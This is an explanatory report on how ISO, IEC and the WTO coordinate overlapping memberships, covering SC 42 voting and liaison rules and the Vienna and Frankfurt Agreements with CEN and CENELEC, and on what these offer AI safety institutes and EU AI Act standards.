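# How ISO, IEC and the WTO coordinate overlapping memberships, and what this offers AI safety institutes

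## Standards, AI safety institutes and the problem of differing memberships

International standards are technical documents that experts from many countries agree on, so that a screw, a plug or a test result from one country can be used in another. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known standards, and the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO) give such standards some weight in trade. ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on artificial intelligence since 2018. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. These institutes now cooperate in a network with ten members. China is not a member of the network, but it sits on the ISO and IEC committee and signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

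Several groups of countries are therefore working on much the same problem, mainly how to test AI systems, and their memberships only partly overlap. ISO, IEC and the WTO have dealt with this kind of overlap for decades and have rules for it. How much those rules could help the institutes depends partly on what kind of document the countries are trying to agree on.

### What a standard is, and when it binds

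A standard is a document that sets out agreed rules, methods or characteristics for repeated use. It is voluntary in itself, but a screw manufacturer follows the ISO standard for threads because its customers' nuts follow it too. In WTO law, a technical regulation is a mandatory rule on a product's characteristics or on how producers make it, and a product that fails to meet it cannot lawfully be sold. A standard and a technical regulation may have the same wording and differ only in whether compliance is compulsory.

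A standard becomes compulsory when something with legal force cites it. In the United States, for example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code for wiring but cannot make anyone follow it. Once a state or city government adopts the code into law, an electrician who departs from it there is breaking the law.

If a law cites a particular edition of a standard, later revisions don't change the legal duty until lawmakers act. If it cites the standard without a date, the committee's next revision changes the duty, and the committee's members, some of them foreign and some employed by the companies concerned, have in effect written part of the law. A law can also make the standard one accepted way to comply instead of the only way. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, if the provider of a high-risk AI system follows the European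 standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, the system is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. A provider that takes another route must itself show that the system meets them.

Contracts have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can require the seller to hold a certificate under a named AI standard. This requirement binds only that seller, and if the seller doesn't meet it, the hospital can bring a claim for breach of contract.

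### Five kinds of standard

AI standards do quite different jobs, and countries that can agree on one kind may get nowhere with another.

ISO/IEC 22989, a terminology standard from 2022, defines the basic concepts of AI. Countries can share its definitions while disagreeing about what to do with the things it defines. ISO normally charges for its standards, but the AI committee backed a request to make this one free, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology.

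Process and management standards concern the organisation that builds or uses a system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which covers how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. An auditor who certifies a company against it examines the company's procedures, so the certificate is weak evidence of how any particular model behaves.

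A measurement standard specifies how to calculate and report a quantity. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, does this for models that sort things into classes. If 10 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent and a model flags none of them, it is right about 990 payments, so its accuracy is 99%, but its recall (the share of frauds it finds) is zero. Two laboratories could therefore report different figures for this model and both be correct, because they measured different things. A measurement standard removes that source of confusion without setting a pass mark.

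Product-testing standards describe how a tester should test the system itself. Singapore has proposed one for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking (scoring systems on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes the proposal as the first international standard of its kind. Of the five kinds of standard, product-testing standards are the closest to the daily work of AI safety institutes.

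Interface standards let separately made products work together. One example is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. It came from industry, without national delegations, and Anthropic later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. In October 2026, the foundation reported more than 300 members, with China's Ant Group among the newest (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Companies tend to adopt interface standards without being required to, because a product that cannot connect to anything is hard to sell. But a developer that skips a safety test still has a working product, so an agreed test has to be backed by a law, a contract or a customer's demand.

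### The three older organisations

ISO, founded in 1947, is a non-governmental organisation of national standards bodies, one from each of more than 170 countries. Its committees write voluntary standards on most subjects outside electrical engineering, from screw threads to quality management.

IEC, founded in 1906, writes the equivalent standards for electrical and electronic technology. National committees represent its member countries. It also runs schemes through which members accept one another's test results for electrical products.

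The WTO, founded in 1995, is an intergovernmental organisation of more than 160 members that administers trade treaties and provides a procedure for resolving disputes under them. It does not write technical standards, but its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, with some exceptions.

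ISO and IEC both cover artificial intelligence, so they handle it through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). In September 2025, SC 42 had 40 publications and 61 active projects, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three had technical staff inside government, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to test whether it could, for instance, help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

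So an institute of this type can report that a model is dangerous, but it cannot fine the developer or forbid the release. Britain chose this arrangement deliberately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government set up an institute to monitor risks while declining to regulate the development of the most advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill that gap but had not done so when the paper was written.

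Few of the institutes are responsible for writing standards. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed the main activities of seven such bodies, and only the entries for the United States and Japan included standards. The British entry listed evaluations, research and international coordination, and the Canadian one listed only evaluations. The European Union's AI Office differs from the others because it is a regulator for the whole EU market and also oversees codes of practice. Some critics already thought that the institutes risked duplicating the work of standards bodies.

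Names and emphases have changed since then. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Despite its name, CAISI does not hold the American seat in ISO. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation, holds that seat, and the British Standards Institution holds the British one. An institute that has devised a good test therefore cannot vote to make it an ISO standard. It has to work through its country's national body, or persuade someone who does.

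### Who belongs to what

The groups grew out of one another, so their memberships are similar but not identical. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains no binding duties and creates no organisation, but it promises support for a network of safety research that would complement "existing and new multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". The endorsing countries evidently expected groups of different sizes to exist side by side.

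Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, a smaller group of leaders went further, backing the creation of AI safety institutes and pledging to nurture networks between them, as the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. The declaration's annex, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), announced an ambition to build an international network "among key partners". China did not sign either document; the signatories of both were the same ten countries and the EU, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

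The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, when it issued its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten founding members were still its only members in July 2026, when they completed a first guidance document on evaluation, as described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI.

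| Group or document | Size | China | Germany and Italy | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| The Network (since November 2024) | 9 countries and the EU | Not a member | No seats of their own | Member |
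| SC 42 (September 2025) | 49 P-members and 26 O-members | Takes part | Take part | Open to its national body |

P-members are participating members, with a duty to vote; O-members observe.

Signing at Seoul was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a seat in the Network. Kenya signed neither Seoul document but became a founding member of the Network six months later. Germany and Italy signed but have no separate seats in the Network, where the European Commission represents the EU. France has its own seat in addition to the Commission's. Nineteen of the 29 original Bletchley signatories, including Brazil, China and India, have no seat of their own.

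The EU's position varies from one group to the next. It signed at Bletchley and at Seoul and is a full member of the Network, but only countries vote in SC 42, where ISO lists the European Commission as an organisation in liaison, which can contribute but not vote. China's position varies even more. It is not in the Network, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 named a Chinese convenor for the working group on computational approaches in SC 42, a committee with an American chair. The Seoul signatories said they wanted to promote international standards for AI safety, and if they mean ISO and IEC standards, they will be drafting them alongside China.

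### Why the mismatch matters

Suppose the Network recommends testing whether a model can break into a computer system by giving it ten attempts and counting it as capable if any attempt works, while SC 42 settles on a single attempt. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 10% under the SC 42 method and about 65% under the Network's (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power). Two governments using different methods could reasonably reach different conclusions about whether the same model is safe to release, and a developer working in both countries would have to run both tests.

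There are reasons to keep some work in a smaller group rather than send everything to the body with the widest membership. In a contribution that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions on biological or cyber weapons. Governments will share such material only with partners they trust. The case for a smaller group is much weaker for methods, such as how many attempts to allow or how to score an answer. The Network has published its own guidance on these matters, so secrecy can hardly be the reason for keeping that guidance from a wider committee.

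Here, a track is a group of countries that develops or negotiates standards under its own membership rules. The Network is one track, SC 42 is another, and a dialogue between the United States and China would be a third. A hub is a body or a shared rule that keeps the work of several tracks consistent. For example, the TBT Agreement is a shared rule that acts as a hub when it directs governments that regulate separately towards the same international standards.

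A 2024 proposal would run the AI groups as parallel tracks and make the safety institutes the hub. The institutes have the technical knowledge for this role, but they are government bodies. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. This is normal for a government agency and common on standards committees, but countries outside the Network would want more assurance about the hub than its expertise provides.

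ISO, IEC and the WTO coordinate overlapping memberships in trade and industry through written rules on who may take part, who votes and what happens when two groups take up the same subject. It is unclear whether such rules can do the same for AI safety. They developed among exporters who lose money when standards diverge and governments that already regulate the products concerned. Most AI safety institutes do not regulate, and the United States and China, two of the countries whose agreement matters most, are rivals in AI.

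## Who joins and who votes in ISO and IEC, and in their AI committee

Each country has one seat in ISO and one in IEC, so an AI safety institute is one of many interested parties at home, alongside companies, ministries and laboratories. Its options in the two organisations depend on specific rules, most of which are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. ISO/IEC (2026) rewrote the Directives for the current edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026 and gives both organisations a single set of procedures for the first time.

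### Grades of membership

ISO has three grades of member, according to its guide to the categories. Full members vote in technical and policy meetings, and adopt and sell ISO standards in their own countries. Correspondent members may also adopt and sell the standards, but attend meetings only as observers. Subscriber members, typically from countries with small economies or young standards systems, keep up with ISO's work but don't take part in it.

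In 2014 and 2015, ISO let correspondents and subscribers join up to five committees and vote on drafts if they wanted to take part but could not yet fund full membership. Under the current guide, correspondents have no vote.

IEC has two grades of member and a programme for countries that are not members. Full members, the national committees, can vote in every technical committee. Associate members see the working documents but can vote in only a few committees they choose. The Affiliate Country Programme gives developing countries free access to a selection of IEC standards and lets them comment on drafts. Affiliates pay no dues and cannot vote.

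In a joint committee such as SC 42, each country has one vote. Some countries have one body in ISO and another in IEC, as Italy does with UNI and CEI. If both want to take part, one of them must take charge of the country's comments and votes, and they send a single delegation.

### Joining a committee

Each national body in ISO or IEC tells the central office, committee by committee, whether it wants to be a P-member, an O-member or neither. P-members must vote on proposals, enquiry drafts and final drafts, and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A committee's existing members don't vote on admitting new ones, so China, which is outside the Network, sits on SC 42 by the same right as the United States.

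A country can lose its P-membership by not taking part. If it misses a ballot, or both skips two meetings in a row and has no experts involved in the work, the central office sends a reminder. If the country doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member and must wait 12 months before asking to return to P-membership. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a country with no view on a draft can keep its status by abstaining on time.

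Under these rules, SC 42 has grown from 31 P-members and 16 O-members in December 2020, according to ISO, to 49 P-members and 26 O-members by September 2025. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, which circulates drafts, compiles comments and proposes how to proceed. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, set it up, and ISO lists Diab's term as ending at the end of 2027. Nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years, so a successor should follow. ANSI will nominate the successor, and two-thirds of the P-members voting in JTC 1 must approve. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position.

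### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard goes through six stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What it takes | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members | Two-thirds of those voting, and experts from at least five of the countries in favour (four in a small committee) | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus | No fixed period |
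| Committee draft | The chair, judging the P-members' views | Consensus; if in doubt, two-thirds of the P-members voting | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | All national bodies | The same as for the enquiry draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office | No vote | 6 weeks |

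The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree. An enquiry draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. A project has 36 months to reach the final vote and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. If it misses the deadline, the central office cancels it.

Much of the detailed drafting happens in the working group. P-members appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than representing a national position. Countries give their formal opinions later, through national committees that mirror the international one. In India, according to the standards body BIS, a committee called LITD 30 considers SC 42's drafts. An AI safety institute ordinarily takes part through its national body. Its staff can sit on the mirror committee and, if the national body appoints them to a working group, help write the test itself. The working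 group's leader, called the convenor, can also invite a specialist as a guest for up to two meetings.

The double test for the enquiry and final drafts can require more than a two-thirds majority. Suppose all 49 P-members of SC 42 vote and no other country does. Thirty-three votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but the 16 votes against would be about 33% of the total, above the one-quarter limit, and the draft would fail. It would need 37 votes in favour, so 13 countries could block it. If 20 other national bodies also voted yes, the 16 votes against would be only 23% of the total, and 33 votes from the P-members would be enough. Abstentions and votes against without a technical reason don't count in either test.

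On these figures, the Network's nine countries could not pass or block a draft by themselves, even if they were all P-members and voted together. China and the United States have one vote each, so each would have to persuade many others.

SC 42 can also publish lesser documents that are easier to approve. A Technical Specification, meant for subjects still under development, needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot, and countries outside the committee cannot vote on it. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority, but the committee must convert or withdraw it within six years. A Technical Report also needs a simple majority and may contain information but no requirements.

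Enterprise Singapore described its proposal for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as an international standard, but ISO lists it as a Technical Specification, so the 49 P-members will decide on it without the wider vote that an International Standard requires. Committees may also publish competing specifications on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Two rival test methods could therefore both carry the ISO/IEC name for a time, which might avoid conflict between countries but would not give developers a single test.

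### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it does require an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Suppose the British delegation objects to a draft red-teaming method because it would make testers publish their prompts. The delegation states its objection at a meeting, the objection goes into the minutes, and the British don't withdraw it. The committee's leaders then decide whether the objectors are an important part of the interests concerned. If they aren't, the leaders record the objection and carry on. If they are, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can go ahead even if they fail, because sustained opposition is not a veto.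 The British could appeal. They could also vote against the enquiry draft later, when the result depends only on the vote count.

This leaves a lot to the judgement of a chair who has no vote, which might reasonably worry a government that distrusts the country running the secretariat. One check is that if the secretariat proposes to advance a committee draft without a meeting, any two P-members can force a meeting by disagreeing.

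A standard can include options when a disagreement reflects real differences between countries. The Directives give mains voltage as an example of a permanent difference and legislation as one that may fade. The committee has to justify the options, keep them few and treat them as equally valid. An AI standard might, for example, fix one way of running a test and offer several ways of reporting the result. If no solution could work across the world's main markets, the project should not go ahead as an International Standard.

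### Liaison: a voice without a vote

Organisations that are not national bodies can take part through one of three categories of ISO/IEC liaison. A category A organisation works with the whole committee. It attends meetings, appoints experts who may lead projects, and can propose new standards. The committee must treat its comments like those of a national body. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that only want to follow the work. A category C organisation joins a single working group, where it can help with the drafting but cannot lead or propose a project.

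To qualify for category A or B, an organisation must be a not-for-profit legal entity and provide its statutes. Its membership must be open worldwide or across a broad region, and it must have relevant expertise and a way of reaching consensus on what it submits. Category C does not explicitly require legal personality or open membership, but the organisation must be multinational in its aims and its standards work. For every category, the central office first consults the national body of the country where the applicant is headquartered. If that body objects, the application goes to the technical management board, which oversees the committees. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must then approve.

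SC 42 has 26 organisations in category A, up from 19 in November 2024. ISO's list of them includes the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It does not include the Network or any AI safety institute.

In SC 42, the European Commission is also in category A, and the European Parliament is in category C. Each of the EU's 27 member states can vote through its national body and coordinate much of its standards work with the others through Europe's own standards organisations.

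A single institute would have trouble qualifying for liaison because it is part of one country's government and has no members. The Network is multinational, but it is based on a mission statement and restricts its membership, so category A looks unlikely. Category C is more promising, since the Directives allow liaison organisations to be "permanent or transient in nature". The conditions may also be applied less strictly than they are written, since the European Commission is in category A although its membership is not open to all applicants.

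### Adopting a document written elsewhere

ISO and IEC can also adopt documents written by others. Until October 2026 they had two main ways to do this. Under the fast-track procedure, a P-member or a category A organisation could send an existing standard straight to the enquiry vote. JTC 1 had a separate route for publicly available specifications, which let consortia it had approved as submitters put forward their own documents. A specification adopted by this route became a full International Standard, unlike the lesser document with a similar name described above. ISO (2026) announced in a circular to its members that a single adoption process would replace both routes.

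Any P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A organisation can now propose a document from any source, if the organisation that wrote it consents. P-members then have four weeks to vote on whether to start, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. The document then goes to the usual 12-week enquiry vote. If it passes and needs no immediate technical changes, the central office publishes it. In that case, the fixed periods in the process add up to about 22 weeks. An organisation that expects to submit several documents can apply to become a Recognized Submitter, which requires an eight-week vote. The status lasts two years at first, and the committee can extend it by five years at a time.

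The Network could use this process without becoming a liaison organisation. For example, Australia's or Japan's national body could propose the Network's guidance on evaluation, provided that the Network's members agreed and had settled who owned the copyright. But the adoption vote is close to a yes-or-no decision on the text as submitted. If comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, and the document can continue only through ordinary development. So the Network would be wise to consult countries outside its membership before it finished writing.

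### What SC 42 has produced

SC 42 had published 6 documents by December 2020. In June 2026, ISO listed 43 as published and another 49 in development. The published documents include the terminology and management standards described earlier, and others on data quality, risk management, bias and the robustness of neural networks.

None of the 43 has generative AI in its title, but five of the documents in development do. Two are amendments that add generative AI to older standards on terminology and machine learning, and both had been through the enquiry vote by June. The third, guidance on the risks of generative AI, had reached the committee draft stage. The other two, on the quality of generative AI's output and on testing text-generating systems (proposed by Singapore), were just starting. A separate specification on red teaming was also just starting, and a standard on what to include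 in AI incident reports was at an early stage.

No title on the list mentions frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) or the cyber and biological capabilities that the institutes test for. General standards on risk management or testing can apply to frontier models, but SC 42 doesn't seem to have a project on the institutes' central question of how to find out whether a model can do something dangerous.

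### Criticisms of the procedure

The most common complaint about ISO and IEC is that they are slow, and for AI it is largely fair. The ballots, one round of comments and publication take 44 weeks at their usual lengths, not counting the time spent drafting and answering objections. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than three years later SC 42 had not published a document with generative AI in its title.

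Defenders can reply that much of the time goes on letting countries consult at home, and that fewer people would use a standard written without this. The new rules also remove some of the delay by shortening votes on proposals and automatically cancelling late projects. An exception to the deadlines that suits the institutes well lets the committee pause a project if several laboratories need to try out a test method before it is settled. The pause doesn't count towards the time limit. Still, a committee working at this pace is better suited to methods that stay useful from one model to the next than to particular sets of test questions.

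People also object to the price of standards. ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards, and charging for them is awkward when a law or a contract requires compliance. Supporters of charging argue that somebody has to pay for the system. National bodies sell standards, and their dues provide most of the funding for the Geneva offices. Adoption could partly solve the problem. When ISO or IEC adopts another organisation's document, that organisation keeps the copyright in its own version and could go on giving it away.

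Companies can also have too much influence. They have no votes in ISO, but they employ many of the experts and can join the national committees that decide how a country votes. The best-known case is Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format, which the industry association Ecma International submitted under the fast-track procedure. The format failed both tests in the first vote in 2007, with 53% of P-members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee had offered business partners incentives to join the national committee and support the format. The Swedish body annulled its vote, officially because one participant had voted twice. The format passed in 2008 after revisions, with 75% of P-members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against. Appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela failed.

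Consumer and trade union organisations now have liaison status in SC 42, and under the Directives national bodies are to take account of all relevant interests. But each national body decides how to do that, so the protection depends on the quality of its national committee. Staff from an AI safety institute could improve such a committee, since they understand the tests and have no product to sell.

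Poorer countries have the same vote as rich ones but less money for experts and travel. Of the 13 working-group convenors that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed for SC 42 and its joint groups in November 2024, 11 came from high-income countries and the other two from China and South Africa. A summary of the parent committee's plenary in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) lists a single O-member, Peru.

ISO has tried to help with "twinning", in which two national bodies partner so that one can build up its skills. An earlier ISO supplement to the Directives presented twinning as a way to make sure that technical work met developing countries' needs. The 2026 edition moved the twinning rules into separate guidance. It also lowers the cost of attending meetings by banning participation fees and encouraging hosts to let people join remotely. The larger burden is probably the time required of people who know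 the subject well enough to argue over a draft, and a country with few AI specialists may have better uses for them.

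## How ISO and IEC share work with Europe under the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

Europe has two standards organisations that mirror ISO and IEC. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) covers most subjects, and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) covers electrical ones. Each has members from 34 countries: the 27 in the EU and seven others, including Britain, Norway and Turkey. All 34 countries also belong to ISO and IEC, generally through the same national bodies.

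ISO has the Vienna Agreement with CEN, and IEC has the Frankfurt Agreement with CENELEC. Each agreement settles which body drafts a standard that both bodies want, and allows a single text to become both an international and a European standard.

### The problem around 1990

In 1985 the European Community decided that new product laws would state only essential requirements, such as that a machine must not injure its operator, and that European standards would supply the technical detail. The Community planned to complete its single market by the end of 1992, so CEN and CENELEC had only a few years to write a great many standards.

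ISO and IEC already had standards, or committees writing them, on many of the subjects the new European standards would cover. Experts faced writing the same standards twice, and the two versions might not agree. Exporters outside Europe had no vote in CEN or CENELEC, and they worried that the European standards could keep their products out.

ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991. IEC and CENELEC made a similar agreement in Lugano that year, revised it in Dresden in 1996 and replaced it with the Frankfurt Agreement in 2016. The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements both commit the European members to working primarily at the international level.

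### Who drafts

The lightest form of cooperation under the Vienna Agreement is an exchange of documents and comments. ISO and CEN committees can also send up to four observers to each other's meetings, or adopt a standard the other side has already published. In the closest form, they develop a standard together.

One committee then takes the lead, drafts the text under its own organisation's rules and handles comments from both sides. ISO leads by default. CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026) explains that CEN can lead only if a simple majority of the ISO committee's P-members from outside CEN agree. CEN's members therefore can't use their own ISO votes to move a project to CEN.

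Under the Frankfurt Agreement (CENELEC, 2016), CENELEC offers its new projects to IEC unless they would be incompatible with European needs. CENELEC can start work while IEC decides. If IEC accepts, the work continues at IEC, but CENELEC may finish it if IEC falls behind the agreed plan. CENELEC also offers IEC the standards it has written alone, in case IEC wants to make them international.

### Two votes on one text

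When a shared draft is ready, the international and European organisations put it to a vote over the same period. A European country votes once in ISO or IEC and once in CEN or CENELEC. Under the Frankfurt Agreement, this parallel voting is automatic for draft international standards, apart from a list of exceptions that CENELEC reviews every year. Under the Vienna Agreement, it happens only if the two committees have chosen to run the project together.

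The two votes can have different results because countries outside Europe take part in only one of them. The Frankfurt Agreement sets out what happens in each case.

| IEC vote | CENELEC vote | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | IEC publishes the standard; CENELEC ratifies it and sets dates for national adoption |
| Passes | Fails | IEC publishes anyway; CENELEC's technical board decides what to do, and may propose European changes |
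| Fails | Passes | IEC does not publish; CENELEC may adopt the text as a European standard |
| Fails | Fails | CENELEC may start its own work or send IEC a new proposal |

Neither side can veto the other's standard. The Vienna Agreement likewise allows ISO and CEN to proceed separately if joint work fails, though their committees first discuss what to do.

European changes to an IEC text are called common modifications. According to CENELEC, they normally add stricter health and safety guarantees. CENELEC offers them to IEC, which can include them when it next revises the text.

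A country may also have good reason to vote differently in its two ballots. It can ignore an IEC standard it dislikes, because the standard is a recommendation, but it has a duty to adopt a European standard.

### The duty to adopt

Every CEN and CENELEC member must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. If CENELEC approves a standard for testing extension leads that differs from Germany's, the German national committee has to publish the European text and withdraw its own, even if it voted against the European one. Manufacturers can still choose whether to follow the standard, but they no longer face a different one in each of the 34 countries.

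Once an international text passes the European vote, 34 countries have to adopt it. ISO and IEC can't require this under their own rules, which let a country vote for a standard and then never adopt it.

The duty also applies to CEN and CENELEC members outside the EU. Britain has left the EU, but the British Standards Institution is still a member of both bodies and has adopted a quality management standard written for the EU's AI Act, a law that Britain doesn't have. The Network's members have made no comparable promise about the guidance they write together, so any of them could approve a testing method in the Network and use another at home.

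### How much Europe takes from ISO and IEC

CENELEC reports that 81% of its documents are identical to IEC's or based on them. Of the documents it published in 2025, 83% were identical to IEC's and 17% were purely European.

CEN takes much less from ISO. In July 2026, 35% of its portfolio was ISO standards adopted without changes and 0.17% was modified ISO standards, so CEN nearly always either adopts an ISO text whole or writes its own. The share is higher among recent publications, at 42% in 2025 and 52% in the first part of 2026.

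Automatic parallel voting probably explains part of the gap between CENELEC and CEN, but their subjects also matter. Electrical products are traded worldwide and have to work together, whereas CEN also covers things like building products, which vary with climate and national tradition.

The share is lower still for harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of a law. Once such a standard is cited in the Official Journal, following it gives a presumption of conformity with that law. At the end of March 2026, 28.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation were identical to ISO standards or based on them.

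### When the text also has to satisfy a law

A joint standard can still serve as a harmonised one. CEN adds Annex Z, which links the standard's clauses to the requirements of the relevant EU law. The annex accompanies the draft through both votes but is published only in the European edition, so a manufacturer in Brazil gets the same technical text without the references to European law.

Consultants working under a Commission contract check whether the text meets the law. If they find at the final stage that it doesn't, the vote stops for up to 12 weeks, in ISO as well as in CEN. The committees' leaders have seven weeks to agree on a remedy. They can revise the draft, drop its link to the law, abandon the project, or separate the two versions and let each organisation continue alone.

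CEN-CENELEC told the European Parliament's internal market committee that the consultants' reviews create extra rounds of work. Where no such review applies, drafting takes an average of 2.6 years for a purely European standard and 2.7 years for one based on ISO or IEC work, a difference of about a month.

### The complaint about European influence

Critics outside Europe complain that the arrangement favours European countries, which have up to 34 votes in ISO and IEC, while the United States and China have one each. Thirteen votes, well under half of CEN's membership, can be enough to block a draft in SC 42. If the Europeans lose a vote in ISO or IEC, they can also write their own standard in CEN or CENELEC.

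Defenders reply that the agreements didn't create these votes. France and Germany would each have a seat in ISO even without CEN, and they don't always agree. Countries outside CEN also have some protection. They decide whether CEN may lead a joint project, and they can comment on CEN's drafts at the enquiry stage. According to a Q&A that ANSI makes available to its experts, CEN has agreed to answer every comment, even on projects outside the Vienna Agreement. Few finished CEN standards become ISO standards by this route. Of the 1,497 documents ISO published in 2025, 375 were joint projects with CEN and 9 were adoptions of CEN standards.

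The reply is convincing about the votes but less so about the second forum. A country outside Europe can comment on a CEN draft but can't vote on it, and a European legal check can hold up a worldwide ballot. Other regions don't have the same arrangement. ISO has agreements with an Arab and a Pan-American standards organisation, but ANSI's *The Vienna Agreement* describes them as generally limited to exchanging information. Still, without the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements, Europe would keep its votes and its right to write its own standards, and outsiders would have less say in how it used either.

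### The European AI committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two organisations for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. SC 42 had been working on AI for five years by then, so JTC 21 has been able to adopt some of its standards and develop others jointly with it, as well as writing its own.

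Europe has adopted SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and its risk management guidance, ISO/IEC 23894. A March 2026 list from CENELEC (2026) also includes the management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which was published internationally more than two years earlier. SC 42 and JTC 21 are also jointly developing ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the records an AI system should keep of its operation.

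However, JTC 21 wrote its own standard for quality management, EN 18286, even though ISO/IEC 42001 already covered much of the same material. It is also writing its own for risk management. SC 42's documents on these two subjects have different purposes from the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI and requires it to manage its work accordingly. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for monitoring the system after sale and a way of reporting serious incidents to the authorities. An organisation could run a good management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and still lack some of these. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European standard means compliance.

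ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Act differ more fundamentally over risk. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO's general approach, which defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly rejected a few hundred applicants from one ethnic group, the bank would lose little business and might rank this as a minor risk to its objectives, but under the Act it would be a central one. The ISO/IEC document tells organisations to consider effects on other people, but it is guidance and sets no requirements, so an auditor couldn't use it to show that a provider had met a legal duty.

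Companies can use both approaches to quality management. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* says that organisations already using ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing management system and the Act's obligations. These companies therefore have more work to do under the European standard, but they don't have to start again.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

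EN 18286 went out to CEN's members for enquiry in October 2025. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the final vote closed on 11 June 2026 and made it the first European standard approved in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. That was about 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards, and the others were still in development.

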